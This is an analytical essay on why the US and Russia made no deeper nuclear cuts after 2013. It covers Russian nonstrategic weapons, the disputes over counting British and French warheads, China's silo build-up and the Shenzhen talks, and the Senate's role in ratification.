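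Around 2010 the US government estimated that Russia had 2,000 to 4,000 nonstrategic nuclear weapons. The United States had roughly 200 bombs in Europe. The Senate's resolution on New START told the president to seek talks on this disparity within a year after the treaty took effect. In March 2011 Obama's national security adviser, Tom Donilon, said that the next agreement should cover both nonstrategic weapons and warheads in storage, according to *Nuclear Reductions After New START* by Diakov, Miasnikov and Kadyshev.

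The Senate demanded talks on nonstrategic nuclear weapons, where Russia led, but ruled out talks on long-range conventional weapons, where the United States led. An equal ceiling on nonstrategic weapons would have required Russia to give up well over a thousand and the United States almost none. Washington could have offered limits on conventional forces in return, but the Senate would not have approved a treaty that contained them.

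Russia softened its position once, in 2020. The Trump administration offered to extend New START if both countries froze their entire stocks of warheads, including nonstrategic ones, and let inspectors into the factories that made them. Ryabkov refused and again brought up space, missile defence and conventional strategic weapons, according to the Deep Cuts Commission's *Russian US Strategic Stability Talks*. Within weeks Russia accepted a one-year political freeze, although the two governments never agreed on how to verify it. Russia was thus willing to stop adding nonstrategic weapons without getting anything on conventional ones in return, but giving up weapons it already had would have been a much larger concession.

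NATO's conventional strength is a weaker argument for rejecting Obama's offer, which mainly concerned long-range weapons, than for keeping Russia's nonstrategic weapons, which are better suited to a war in Europe. Cutting deployed strategic warheads from 1,550 to about 1,000 would have left all of those nonstrategic weapons in place. Russia could have accepted that cut and still refused to negotiate about them.

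### Russia's own precision weapons

In July 2013, Putin told war veterans that Russia would build powerful precision weapons equal in capability to weapons of mass destruction, Interfax's *Putin* (2013) reported. Less than a month earlier, he had complained about foreign precision weapons. Russia fired its new long-range cruise missiles in Syria in 2015. It also developed the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that the United States said violated the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. The Trump administration left that treaty in 2019.

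A country that fears these weapons has good reason to want some, so Russia was not necessarily hypocritical in buying them. But if conventional weakness kept Russia's nuclear forces large, as Moscow argued, better conventional weapons should have made cuts easier. In *Russia and strategic non-nuclear deterrence*, Akimenko (2021) found that Russian military thinking moved towards non-nuclear deterrence, but that Russia pressed ahead with new nuclear weapons at the same time. Many of its new missiles can carry either kind of warhead. Russia's count of deployed strategic warheads was higher in September 2022 than in March 2013, even though its conventional forces had improved for most of that period. Conventional weakness can therefore have been only part of the reason that Russia kept so many.

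### After the losses in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine reversed much of that improvement. Russia lost a large part of its conventional forces and used up many of its precision missiles, and Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2024) expected this to make it rely more on nuclear weapons. Ukraine also showed that conventional weapons can damage a nuclear force. In June 2025 it smuggled drones into Russia and used them to destroy or damage at least ten bombers at their bases, including some of a type that can carry long-range nuclear missiles.

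NATO has grown stronger near Russia's borders. Finland, which joined in 2023, and Poland have JASSM missiles, and Germany and the Netherlands have ordered them. The longer-range version flies about 1,000 kilometres, and northern Finland is only a few hundred kilometres from the bases of Russia's Northern Fleet submarines. In 2013 a Russian planner worried mainly about American ships and aircraft, but by 2026 several European governments also had, or would soon have, missiles of the kind Snyder found could destroy a silo.

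These changes have not yet led Russia to build many more nonstrategic weapons. US Strategic Command predicted a significant increase about five years ago, but Kristensen and colleagues find that it has not happened. The command's March 2026 estimate of "up to 2,000" is no higher than the top of the range American officials had given for several years.

Russian officials still link conventional and nuclear weapons. In November 2026, just after the Shenzhen meeting, Ryabkov said there was no basis for formal nuclear arms talks with the United States, with or without China. Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026) quotes him as adding that, with new types of weapons appearing, it would be "rash" to reduce stability to nuclear weapons alone.

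## Why did Russia want British and French warheads counted?

Lavrov said in June 2013 that further cuts must involve other nuclear states, reviving a Soviet demand more than forty years old. Britain and France are American allies whose missiles can reach Moscow, and no treaty between Washington and Moscow has limited them.

### From SALT to the INF Treaty

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), allowed the Soviet Union up to 62 modern missile submarines and the United States 44. Nine days before the signing, the Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that this difference only partly made up for the West's advantages at sea. In his view, the United States and its NATO allies could have 50 such submarines between them, with 800 missile launchers. The Americans already had 41 submarines with 656 launchers, which left nine submarines and 144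 launchers for the allies. If the allies added to the submarines they had or were building, Semenov said, the Soviet Union would claim the right to add the same number. The Americans replied that they did not accept this reasoning. Both delegations repeated their positions on the day the two leaders signed the agreement.

The demand was a bigger obstacle in the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) in the early 1980s. The Soviet Union had deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe, and NATO planned to deploy new American missiles in response. President Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have any such missiles. Moscow proposed that it and NATO each cut to 300 medium-range missiles and aircraft in Europe, with British and French ones counted in NATO's total, according to an American statement kept by the Reagan Library (1982).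 Time counted more than 250 British and French missiles and bombers, so the United States could have kept fewer than 50.

In December 1982 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce the SS-20s aimed at Western Europe from 250 to about 162, the number of British and French missiles (Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*). A Pentagon official described such a deal as "zero missiles for the U.S. and hundreds for them" (Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise*). The French president, François Mitterrand, said of the Soviet demand, "I will remain deaf" (Time's *Diplomacy*).

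In 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French weapons. Under the INF Treaty, which he and Reagan signed the next year, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016), and Britain and France gave up none. START, the Moscow Treaty and New START did not count British or French weapons either. Moscow evidently disliked leaving them out, but accepted it when it wanted an agreement.

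### Putin's version

The timing does not quite fit Pifer's suspicion that Moscow began using other countries' arsenals as a pretext only after its complaint about missile defence weakened. In February 2012, more than a year before Washington cancelled the fourth phase, Putin called for all nuclear powers to take part in further disarmament. "We cannot disarm while other nuclear powers are increasing their arms," he said, as quoted in Arbatov, Acton and Dvorkin's *Prospects of Engaging the United Kingdom and France in Nuclear Arms Control* (2014). Ryabkov made the same argument three weeks before the Berlin speech, according to RIA Novosti's *Russia Calls For Multilateral Nuclear Cuts* (2013).

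This was wrong as a complaint about Britain and France. Arbatov and colleagues pointed out that both had recently been reducing their forces without asking for anything in return. They also found that no Russian politician or expert had made a practical proposal for cuts among several countries. The demand was not new in 2013, but Russia had done very little to turn it into a proposal other governments could negotiate.

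### How much difference would 550 warheads make?

Lavrov made the best version of the argument much later, in January 2026. He said that Britain and France are bound to the United States by mutual obligations within NATO, so Russia cannot assess the American nuclear threat without including their weapons (TASS, *Russia considers British, French arsenals in nuclear security matters*). A limit on the United States alone would also leave its allies free to build more. If the American and Russian arsenals shrink while the British and French ones stay the same, the allies account for a growing share of the warheads Russia faces.

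In 2013 France had about 300 warheads and Britain about 250. The table compares their combined 550 with three ceilings. It also shows what would happen, according to the exchange model, if all of them were added to an American first strike on Russia.

| Ceiling for the United States and for Russia | 550 as a share of the ceiling | Russian survivors, US attack alone | Russian survivors, 550 more attacking |
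|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 35% | 608 | 520 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 392 | 323 |
| 300 | 183% | 118 | 90 |

*Illustrative, with 30 percent of Russia's warheads hidden and the model's other inputs as before.*

The percentages make the allied forces look larger than they were, because they compare every warhead Britain and France owned with only the deployed strategic warheads of the United States and Russia. Russia's whole stockpile in 2013 was about 4,500 warheads, and the 550 British and French warheads equaled 12 percent of that. Obama's offer would not have changed this figure unless Russia had dismantled the warheads it took off its missiles.

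The last two columns also favor Russia's case, because in them Britain and France fire all their warheads in a surprise attack and keep none to deter retaliation. Even then, Russia would have 323 warheads left under a ceiling of 1,000. The British and French attack would reduce the number of surviving Russian warheads by 18 percent at that ceiling, compared with 14 percent at 1,550, so the cut Obama proposed would have made the allied warheads only slightly more dangerous to Russia.

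Arbatov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They saw no obvious or urgent military need to include other nuclear states, except China, even if the United States and Russia each went down to about 1,000 deployed warheads. Two of the three were Russian, including Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general, so this view was not held only by Americans.

Russia's argument is stronger as a claim about parity. If Washington and Moscow had each cut to 1,000 warheads, the United States, Britain and France would have had 1,550 between them, using the same mixed way of counting. A government that wants to equal the whole Western alliance would find that hard to accept, however many of its own warheads could survive an attack. OSW similarly thought Moscow cared about its rank among nuclear powers.

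### What London, Paris and Washington answered

Britain and France have always insisted that their forces are independent and too small to belong in talks between the two largest nuclear powers. France has the better claim to independence. It takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning and does not formally assign its forces to the alliance, according to a House of Commons Library briefing. Britain's forces are harder to separate from America's because its submarines carry the American Trident missile.

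Britain and France also differed over whether they would ever join a treaty. In 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, promised that Britain would "willingly" include its 1 percent of the world's nuclear weapons when doing so would be useful. Acton, who wrote the 2014 study's section on British and French policy, thought she almost certainly did not mean the next treaty or the one after. Some French officials told him privately that France had no role in any treaty except one abolishing nuclear weapons, and they did not think abolition was achievable.

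American officials agreed that talks should eventually include other countries, but wanted one more agreement with Russia first. Pifer's proposal for that agreement went further than Obama's. It would have left the United States and Russia with 2,000 to 2,500 warheads each, including stored ones, still six or seven times as many as France had.

Taken literally, the positions of Russia and the smaller nuclear powers made progress impossible. Dvorkin wrote that officials from the smaller powers generally said they would negotiate once the American and Russian arsenals had come down to levels comparable with their own. Lavrov said Russia could not come down to comparable levels unless those powers negotiated.

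### Four ways to include them

Under a joint ceiling, Russia would have one warhead limit and the United States, Britain and France would share another, as Semenov suggested for submarines in 1972. This version would suit Moscow best. At 1,000 warheads a side, Britain and France would use up 550 and leave the United States with 450, less than half of Russia's total. The United States also has allies in Asia to protect, and it would have to remove a warhead each time France added one. France would have to treat its force as part of an American-led total, which it has refused to do for decades.

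Britain and France could accept separate caps, perhaps through talks with Russia parallel to the American ones. Arbatov described a school of experts who think agreements are possible only between countries that deter each other, a view that would favour separate caps. But if the two countries had limits of 300 and 250 while the United States and Russia had 1,000 each, the treaty would formalize the West's numerical lead. Russia would therefore probably ask for a higher limit than the United States, which the Senate would be very unlikely to approve. Britain and France would object to inspections and to binding limits on forces they already consider minimal.

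Dvorkin, like Pifer, proposed that Britain and France declare that they would not build up beyond current levels, though they could still replace old weapons with new ones. Britain and France would have given up almost nothing by making this pledge in 2013. Russia could have objected that a declaration is easy to withdraw, and Britain's later decision to raise its limit suggests that this worry would have been fair. But a pledge tied to Russian cuts might have made that decision harder.

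Acton preferred to begin with a regular exchange of data. Britain and France would first give total numbers of warheads and missiles, then break them down by type and base, and might eventually disclose how many warheads sat on each missile. The negotiators would have needed new definitions, because France calls its air-launched cruise missiles strategic, while their range is too short to qualify under American and Russian rules. President François Hollande said in 2015 that France had 54 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arms Control and Proliferation Profile*. British and French officials saw little point in an exchange without China, which was far more secretive than they were. Acton suggested persuading them by offering to postpone any demand that they join formal talks. That might have worked, but the exchange would have given Russia only information about British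 and French forces, without limiting them.

Russia could also have accepted a ceiling of 1,000 warheads and declared, as Semenov did in 1972, that it would add more if America's allies did. This would have directly addressed the risk of an allied buildup without requiring a British or French signature. Washington could have rejected the statement and still signed the treaty, as it did in 1972.

### Larger ceilings and closer cooperation

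Since 2021 Britain and France have made Russia's complaint more reasonable. That year Britain raised the limit on its stockpile from 225 to 260 warheads and stopped publishing how many it had. Kristensen and Korda do not think the stockpile grew in 2025, however. Britain also plans to buy 12 American F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangement, in which allied aircraft would carry American bombs in a war. That would give the Royal Air Force its first nuclear role since 1998.

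In July 2025 Britain and France announced in the Northwood Declaration that their nuclear forces were independent but could be coordinated, and set up a joint group to oversee the coordination. On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in French warheads, the first since 1992 according to CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech*. He did not say how many France would add, and he announced that it would no longer publish its warhead numbers (Flatoff 2026, *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*). France will also let its nuclear-armed jets deploy temporarily to allied countries. Nine countries had shown interest in the French plan by June, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

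These steps rule out, for now, the two easiest ways of including Britain and France. France cannot promise not to enlarge its arsenal while it is doing so, and neither country publishes the totals with which Acton's data exchange would have begun. The steps also weaken the argument that British and French forces are unrelated to NATO's, although Macron stressed that his changes complement the alliance's deterrent, and France has not joined NATO's nuclear planning.

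The British and French arsenals have barely changed. Outside estimates for early 2026 are about 290 French warheads and 225 British ones. The total of 515 is slightly lower than in 2013 and equals 12 percent of Russia's stockpile. If Britain built up to its new limit and France returned to 300, the total would be 560.

### The demand since 2023

When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he said any return to the treaty would have to take British and French forces into account. Russian officials have been less consistent about when those forces should be included. In September 2025 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that Russia and the United States should talk first and that Britain and France would have to join eventually, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Kremlin says UK, French arsenals must join nuclear disarmament talks* (2025). By February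 2026 Moscow was responding to Washington's wish to include China by saying that if China joined, Britain and France should too, The Moscow Times (2026) reported. In October Peskov told reporters that the talks were a matter for Moscow and Washington but could not ignore the European arsenals, according to RIA Novosti.

France's position has not changed much either. The day after New START expired, the French Foreign Ministry's *Expiry of the New START Treaty* (2026) supported arms control between the states with the largest arsenals. France itself offered more discussion of risks and doctrines among the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those five have held such discussions since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), which calls on them to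 freeze the size of their forces.

Russia will apparently discuss nuclear risks without Britain and France, but it still wants their warheads counted in any talks on warhead numbers. In September 2026 the Russian ambassador Grigory Berdennikov called a format of three nuclear powers "absolutely insufficient" for arms control, Lenta.ru reported. Ten weeks later in Shenzhen, Putin agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks with only the United States and China. On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, now a senator, who had cited other nuclear powers as a diplomat in 2013, said that if reductions ever resumed, it would be essential to add up the West's total, according to Vesti.

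## How did China's nuclear build-up affect American and Russian cuts?

China had about 250 warheads when Obama spoke in Berlin in 2013 and has about 620 now, a far larger increase than Britain's or France's. American officials cite this growth as a reason to reject any new limit that leaves China out, and some cite it as a reason to deploy more than 1,550 warheads. But most of the growth came after 2019, too late to explain why Russia turned down Obama's offer.

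### China in 2013

When Obama proposed cutting to 1,000 deployed warheads, he knew roughly how large China's arsenal was. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) reports that even in 2019, most of China's 290 or so warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. American critics of the offer feared that China would later "sprint to parity" if the United States came down to a level that China could afford to match.

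A few people thought China was already hiding a huge arsenal. A Georgetown University study in 2011 suggested it might have as many as 3,000 warheads in its tunnels. The following year Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, estimated 1,600 to 1,800. Both figures look much too high. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 assessment of China's plutonium and enriched uranium, and judge that those stocks might support about 1,000 warheads.

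Russia had more reason than the United States to think about China. Zhang writes that China built its 1980s force against the Soviet Union and stopped expanding it once it could strike back at Soviet cities. Arbatov and colleagues thought other countries' arsenals could be dealt with later, but they made an exception for China, Russia's neighbour. Even so, Russia would have had four times as many deployed warheads as China had in total. In public, Russian officials spoke of "other nuclear states" and avoided describing China as a threat.

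For almost eight years after Obama's 2013 Berlin speech, China's forces were at most a minor obstacle to further cuts. In 2020, the Trump administration made China's participation in the talks a condition for extending New START, but China did not attend the talks in Vienna. The Pentagon publicly estimated China's stockpile that year in the low 200s of warheads. Washington dropped the condition within months, and the Biden administration extended the treaty in 2021 without China.

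### The silo fields

In the summer of 2021, researchers studying commercial satellite images found that China was building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120, 110 and 90 silos. China is adding 30 more silos for an older type of missile in the mountains further south. Kristensen and colleagues count 475 Chinese launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States, compared with 400 deployed American ICBMs. The new fields are beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles, the weapons that worried Russian planners.

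| Source | Current estimate | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, December 2025 | "Low 600s" through 2024 | More than 1,000 by 2030 |
| SIPRI, June 2026 | About 620 in January 2026 | Might pass 1,000 by 2030 |
| Federation of American Scientists, July 2026 | About 620 | 1,500 by 2035 "potentially feasible" |

*Chinese nuclear warheads. SIPRI is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.*

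These three estimates are not independent, since Kristensen and Korda work on both the SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists figures. The forces they can see do not account for the Pentagon's total, so to reach it they have to assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of those silos, while SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) says they hold hundreds of missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though China could have loaded missiles between pictures.

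The projections are even weaker. The Pentagon seems to have extrapolated from the growth rate between 2019 and 2023. Its 2022 report projected 1,500 warheads by 2035, but the last three reports omit that figure, and the latest describes production as slowing. In 1984, American intelligence predicted more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, which was several times too many. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, thinks recent estimates have been too low, and quotes the general then in charge of American nuclear forces as saying that China had "outpaced every previous estimate".

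China keeps nearly all its warheads apart from their missiles, so comparing its total with the 1,550 deployed American warheads overstates the relative size of its arsenal. Its 620 warheads are about a sixth of the American military stockpile, and 1,000 would be about a quarter.

### Does the United States need enough for both?

The two-peer problem is how the United States can deter Russia and China at once when both have large nuclear forces. Whether it needs more warheads depends on what it wants to do with them.

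If the United States wants to be able to absorb a surprise attack and then destroy its enemies' hardened sites with two warheads each, it needs 500 surviving warheads for 250 sites in Russia and another 700 for China's 350 new silos. If it wants only to threaten terrible retaliation, 100 surviving warheads for each country might be enough.

In the exchange model, 32.8 percent of a force survives when 30 percent is hidden, and 52 percent survives when half is hidden, as it might be if the United States had time to send more submarines to sea. Dividing the survivors needed by those percentages gives the size of the force:

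| American aim after a surprise attack | Survivors needed | Force needed, 30% hidden | Force needed, 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy hardened sites in Russia | 500 | 1,524 | 962 |
| Destroy hardened sites in Russia and China | 1,200 | 3,659 | 2,308 |
| Retaliate against Russia | 100 | 305 | 192 |
| Retaliate against Russia and China | 200 | 610 | 385 |

*Illustrative, with the model's other inputs as before.*

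The United States would need twice as many warheads to retaliate against both Russia and China as against Russia alone, but the total would still be well below 1,000. A joint attack would destroy only slightly more of the American force. If Russia and China together could aim four warheads at each American target instead of two, 301 of 1,000 American warheads would survive instead of 328, because the additional warheads could not destroy weapons the attackers could not find.

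If a government insists on destroying silos, China's new fields raise the number of warheads it needs far above New START's limit, even with half the force hidden. With 30 percent hidden, it would need almost every warhead in the American stockpile. A planner who aimed one warhead at each site and accepted an 80 percent chance of destroying it would need 1,154 warheads with half the force hidden. The result therefore depends on the planner's standards, but on the usual standard of two warheads per silo, China has created a lower limit on warhead numbers that did not exist in 2013.

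China can raise the counterforce requirement by building silos without putting missiles in them, since the United States would have to target any silo it didn't know was empty. Many silos would also be empty after a surprise attack by China, because their missiles would already have been fired.

### The argument in Washington

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Arms Control Association in June 2023 that the United States did not need to outnumber Russia and China combined to deter them. He offered to talk to Russia about what should follow New START and to China without preconditions. But he also said that the size of China's build-up would affect the limits Washington could accept after 2026, so he did not promise another cut.

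Four months later, the Strategic Posture Commission, which Congress had set up with six members chosen by each party, reached a different conclusion. It said the planned modernisation of American nuclear forces was essential but not sufficient, and that their size must take account of possible combined aggression by Russia and China. It recommended preparing to put stored warheads back on missiles, planning for the next ICBM to carry several warheads, and buying more bombers and missile submarines than planned, but it did not publish a number of warheads. It also wanted the government to settle its strategy for facing two peers before deciding what arms control limits to seek.

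A week before the commission's report came out, Charles Glaser, James Acton and Steve Fetter wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the existing American arsenal could deter both Russia and China. They argued that the United States would need more warheads in response to more Chinese silos only if it tried to destroy those silos. They thought the attempt would fail, because enough Chinese weapons would survive to devastate American cities, and that it would encourage both rivals to build more.

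The arithmetic supports their argument about retaliation. It would be harder to persuade a president to stop targeting the other side's nuclear forces. Obama declined to do so when China had 250 warheads. The commission never showed how many additional warheads would make a joint attack less likely. The Biden administration moved some way towards the commission's view. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, a White House arms control official, said the United States might need more deployed weapons in the coming years if its rivals' arsenals kept growing.

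### American policy since New START expired

In January 2026 Trump told *The New York Times* that he would like China in a new treaty but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". His officials sounded less flexible after New START expired. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said on 6 February that a new agreement had to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address the "breakout growth" of China's stockpile. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) reports that he also said the United States would expand its forces only if the president ordered it. DiNanno did not explain where such talks could take place or what each side would gain from them.

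Three days earlier, Gottemoeller had drawn the opposite lesson from China's growth. She told a Senate committee that it would harm American security to face the Chinese build-up and "a rapid Russian upload campaign" at the same time. The numbers support her argument. By the Federation of American Scientists' estimates, Russia could put 600 to 700 stored warheads back on its missiles, about as many as China has in total, and could probably do it sooner than China could build 400 more. If the United States does have to plan against its rivals' combined forces, a limit on Russia's larger force is worth more than before, but the equal limit Russia would demand on American forces is harder to accept.

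Kristensen told Breaking Defense (2025) that "one part of Russia" likes the Chinese build-up because it helps Russia stand up to the United States. This would be a large change from 2013, when OSW thought Moscow was anxious to stay well ahead of China in nuclear weapons.

### Why is China building?

Beijing denies that its policy has changed. In a white paper in November 2025, it repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first and that it kept its forces at the "minimum level required for national security". It has never defined that level and has barely acknowledged the silo fields.

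Zhang attributes the growth to a change in whom China's leaders saw as their main adversary. They had always wanted to be able to retaliate reliably against that adversary. After 2011 they came to see it as the United States, but they had few nuclear weapons that could reach American territory. They decided on the scale of the new force during Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, mainly because they feared that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could together prevent them from retaliating.

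China had much better grounds for that fear than Russia did. Suppose that in 2019 China had 100 warheads able to reach the United States and could hide a tenth of them. About 14 would have survived an American first strike, and three or four of those would have got through if the United States had fired two interceptors at each. With 400 such warheads, roughly what Kristensen and colleagues now assign to China's ICBMs, about 54 would survive and 38 would get past the 44 American interceptors. A defence with 500 interceptors could stop nearly all of the 54, so Golden Dome gives Beijing a reason to keep building.

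Silos are a strange choice, however, for a country worried about whether its warheads would survive an attack. If China had 400 warheads and hid 30 percent of them on mobile launchers and submarines, 131 would survive, almost as many as from a force of 1,000 with 10 percent hidden. Silos make more sense if China plans to launch its missiles before an incoming attack lands. The Pentagon believes that China does plan this, and counts five Chinese early-warning satellites. Kristensen and colleagues agree that China is acquiring the means to launch this way, but do not consider this proof of a more aggressive policy, since the United States and Russia have long kept the same option.

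Tong Zhao, another specialist on China's nuclear policy, emphasises politics over survival. Semafor's *China’s nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises his argument that Chinese leaders believed apparent weakness was inviting American assertiveness and wanted to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". He also notes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy, which is a reason for caution about any account based on their writing, including Zhang's.

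Some American officials suspect that China wants parity, or a force that could coerce its neighbours or fight a limited nuclear war, perhaps over Taiwan. Parity is the least convincing of these aims, because 1,500 warheads would be less than half the present American stockpile. There is more evidence for the limited-war explanation. The Pentagon reports that China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that it has accurate regional missiles suited to carrying them. China would not need either of these to threaten American cities in retaliation.

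China's concern for the survival of its nuclear forces probably explains why the build-up began better than it explains every part of it. If Zhang is right that the extent of the build-up depends heavily on American missile defences and counterforce weapons, Washington could offer to limit those in arms control talks and expect concessions in return. If Zhao is right, China would want a larger arsenal whatever happened to the American missile defence project Golden Dome.

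### "Unfair, unreasonable" and impossible

When invited to join arms control talks, China replies that the two largest nuclear powers must make deep cuts first. In 2020 Fu Cong, then its senior arms control official, said that China would gladly join if the United States came down to China's level. In October 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told the United Nations that the state with the largest arsenal should make "drastic and substantive reductions", according to Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported that the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said the same day that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of America's or Russia's, and that asking China to join disarmament talks at this stage was unfair, unreasonable and impossible.

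This is a fair argument against equal percentage cuts, which would preserve a sixfold American lead. It is a weaker argument against a ceiling on future growth, because China could, for instance, promise to stop at 1,000 warheads without giving up any it has.

China prefers to talk about how countries would use nuclear weapons. In 2024 it proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers sign a treaty promising not to use nuclear weapons first against one another. Inspectors could not verify such a promise, and the United States has never made one, partly because its allies count on the possibility that it would use nuclear weapons if they were losing a conventional war.

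China has accepted one official consultation with the United States on nuclear arms control, a November 2023 meeting in Washington where senior diplomats discussed nuclear policy and ways of reducing risks. In July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of another round because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department compared this linking of arms control to another dispute with Russia's behaviour. China may also have thought it would lose little by protesting this way, since it had shown little interest in explaining its build-up to the Americans. Some cooperation continued, and that September China notified Washington before test-launching an ICBM into the Pacific.

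### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, with AI also on the agenda. In a joint declaration they repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", words that Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on in 1985. They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They did not agree to limit their arsenals or to take steps towards limits.

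Shortly before the meeting, Trump told Fox News that he would love China to stop building, and that the Chinese had answered, "will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" He said that would be "a hard thing for me to do", though he also thought that a country needs only about ten. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that Washington and Moscow make deep cuts first. If Trump's account is accurate, though, the Chinese had made that demand in private and specified a cut of 2,000 weapons.

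A cut of 2,000 warheads would be surprisingly moderate. It would reduce the American stockpile from 3,700 to 1,700, still almost three times the Chinese level that Fu Cong had asked for. About 1,930 of the stockpiled warheads are in storage, so the United States could make nearly the whole cut without touching a deployed weapon. That would leave it almost no upload capacity to match Russia's, unless Russia gave up its own. If the Chinese were also counting retired warheads, the 1,300 or so awaiting dismantlement would cover about two-thirds of the request. Nobody has published the Chinese side of the conversation, so the request may have been an offer, an opening bid or a way of ending the discussion.

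According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump*, Trump told Reuters on his flight home that Xi agreed with him on the concept of limits, but that it was very hard for anyone with 4,000 weapons to give up half. He had also said that he would be fine with inspections in all three countries. Feng (2026), in *Donald Trump’s Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China’s Hands*, had predicted that Xi would listen and perhaps nod without changing his plans. Feng argues that Beijing uses the promise of talks, and the threat to leave them, to win concessions elsewhere. The suspension of talks in 2024 fits this argument, although it has not stopped Washington from arming Taiwan.

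Ryabkov, who saw no basis for formal talks, said the next day that the meeting might still become "a certain starting point", RIA Novosti reported. A month earlier he had said that Russia and the United States discussed arms control only at occasional meetings on the sidelines of other events.

### How three countries can all wait

The United States wants China included before it accepts new limits, but China wants the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it joins. Russia accepts that China may stay out, but says that Britain and France must join if China does. Britain and France also want the largest arsenals to shrink first. Each government can therefore say that it is willing to accept limits but that another must act first.

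This deadlock could arise even if the United States, Russia and China all sincerely preferred smaller arsenals, provided the others had them too. The first to cut would still risk the others benefiting from its reduction without making their own, so each would wait. A government that did not want cuts at all could take the same public position without giving anything up, and outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference.

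Delay in agreeing on new limits affects the United States, Russia and China unequally. If China's arsenal grows as the Pentagon expects, a freeze in 2030 would leave it with over 1,000 warheads instead of 620, so China has little reason to hurry. The delay leaves the United States facing a larger Chinese arsenal, with no limit on Russia's.

The United States and Russia could cut their arsenals without China signing on if their treaty let both increase them again once China passed an agreed number of warheads. For example, the treaty could limit each to 1,000 deployed warheads and suspend that limit if China's stockpile exceeded 1,000. This would give China a reason to restrain its build-up, since exceeding that number would free the other two to expand. But the United States and Russia would have to agree on how to count warheads in a country that allows no inspectors, and the Pentagon officials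 doing the counting would have a stake in the result. The arrangement would also not satisfy American planners who already want two warheads for every Chinese silo.

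## Would Washington and Moscow have accepted deeper cuts without these disputes?

Washington and Moscow probably would not have accepted deeper cuts in 2013 even if they had settled their disputes over missile defence, conventional weapons and other countries' arsenals. Obama wanted a smaller arsenal, but another treaty would almost certainly have failed in the Senate. Russia was replacing its Soviet-era missiles, and Putin's chief of staff said publicly that it did not want to give up the new ones.

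### Two-thirds of the Senate

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 if all 100 vote. New START passed in 2010 with six votes to spare, but in unusually good conditions. According to Roll Call's *Does Obama Have the Votes for Another Nuclear Treaty?* (2013), the vote came in the last weeks of the old Senate, when some Republicans were retiring or had just won new terms and were freer to vote yes. Thirteen Republicans voted for the treaty, but only seven of them were still senators when Obama spoke in Berlin. Even with the support of all seven and every Democrat, a new treaty would have fallen about six votes short.

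Even those seven were doubtful. Bob Corker of Tennessee had voted for New START, but by 2012 he was suggesting that he might oppose any new treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Senator May Oppose New Treaties*. To win votes in 2010, the administration had promised to seek more than $200 billion over ten years for nuclear weapons and the factories that make them, the Arms Control Association reported. Corker complained that it was falling behind on that promise. John Kerry, then chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, replied that the administration had requested the full amount for 2012 and that the House of Representatives had cut it.

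Obama's aides had "no appetite" for another treaty, according to a New York Times report cited in the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *Ideology Trumps Facts at Brandenburg Gate* (2013). They preferred a nonbinding deal, an option Obama had left open. Two dozen Republican senators wrote to Secretary of State Kerry, insisting on a treaty. Corker said Kerry had already promised him one, but a State Department official told Government Executive that Kerry had promised only to consult the committee. Bruce Blair, a co-founder of Global Zero, told the Star Tribune that pursuing a treaty would be "practically a death knell for arms control".

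The law left Obama some room to agree to nonbinding reductions without Congress. A 1961 act forbids the president to "obligate" the United States to significant arms reductions except by treaty or with the approval of both houses of Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* explains that successive administrations have interpreted "obligate" as covering only legally binding promises. When the Senate approved New START, it declared that further reductions should come only by treaty, but this declaration also covered only binding ones.

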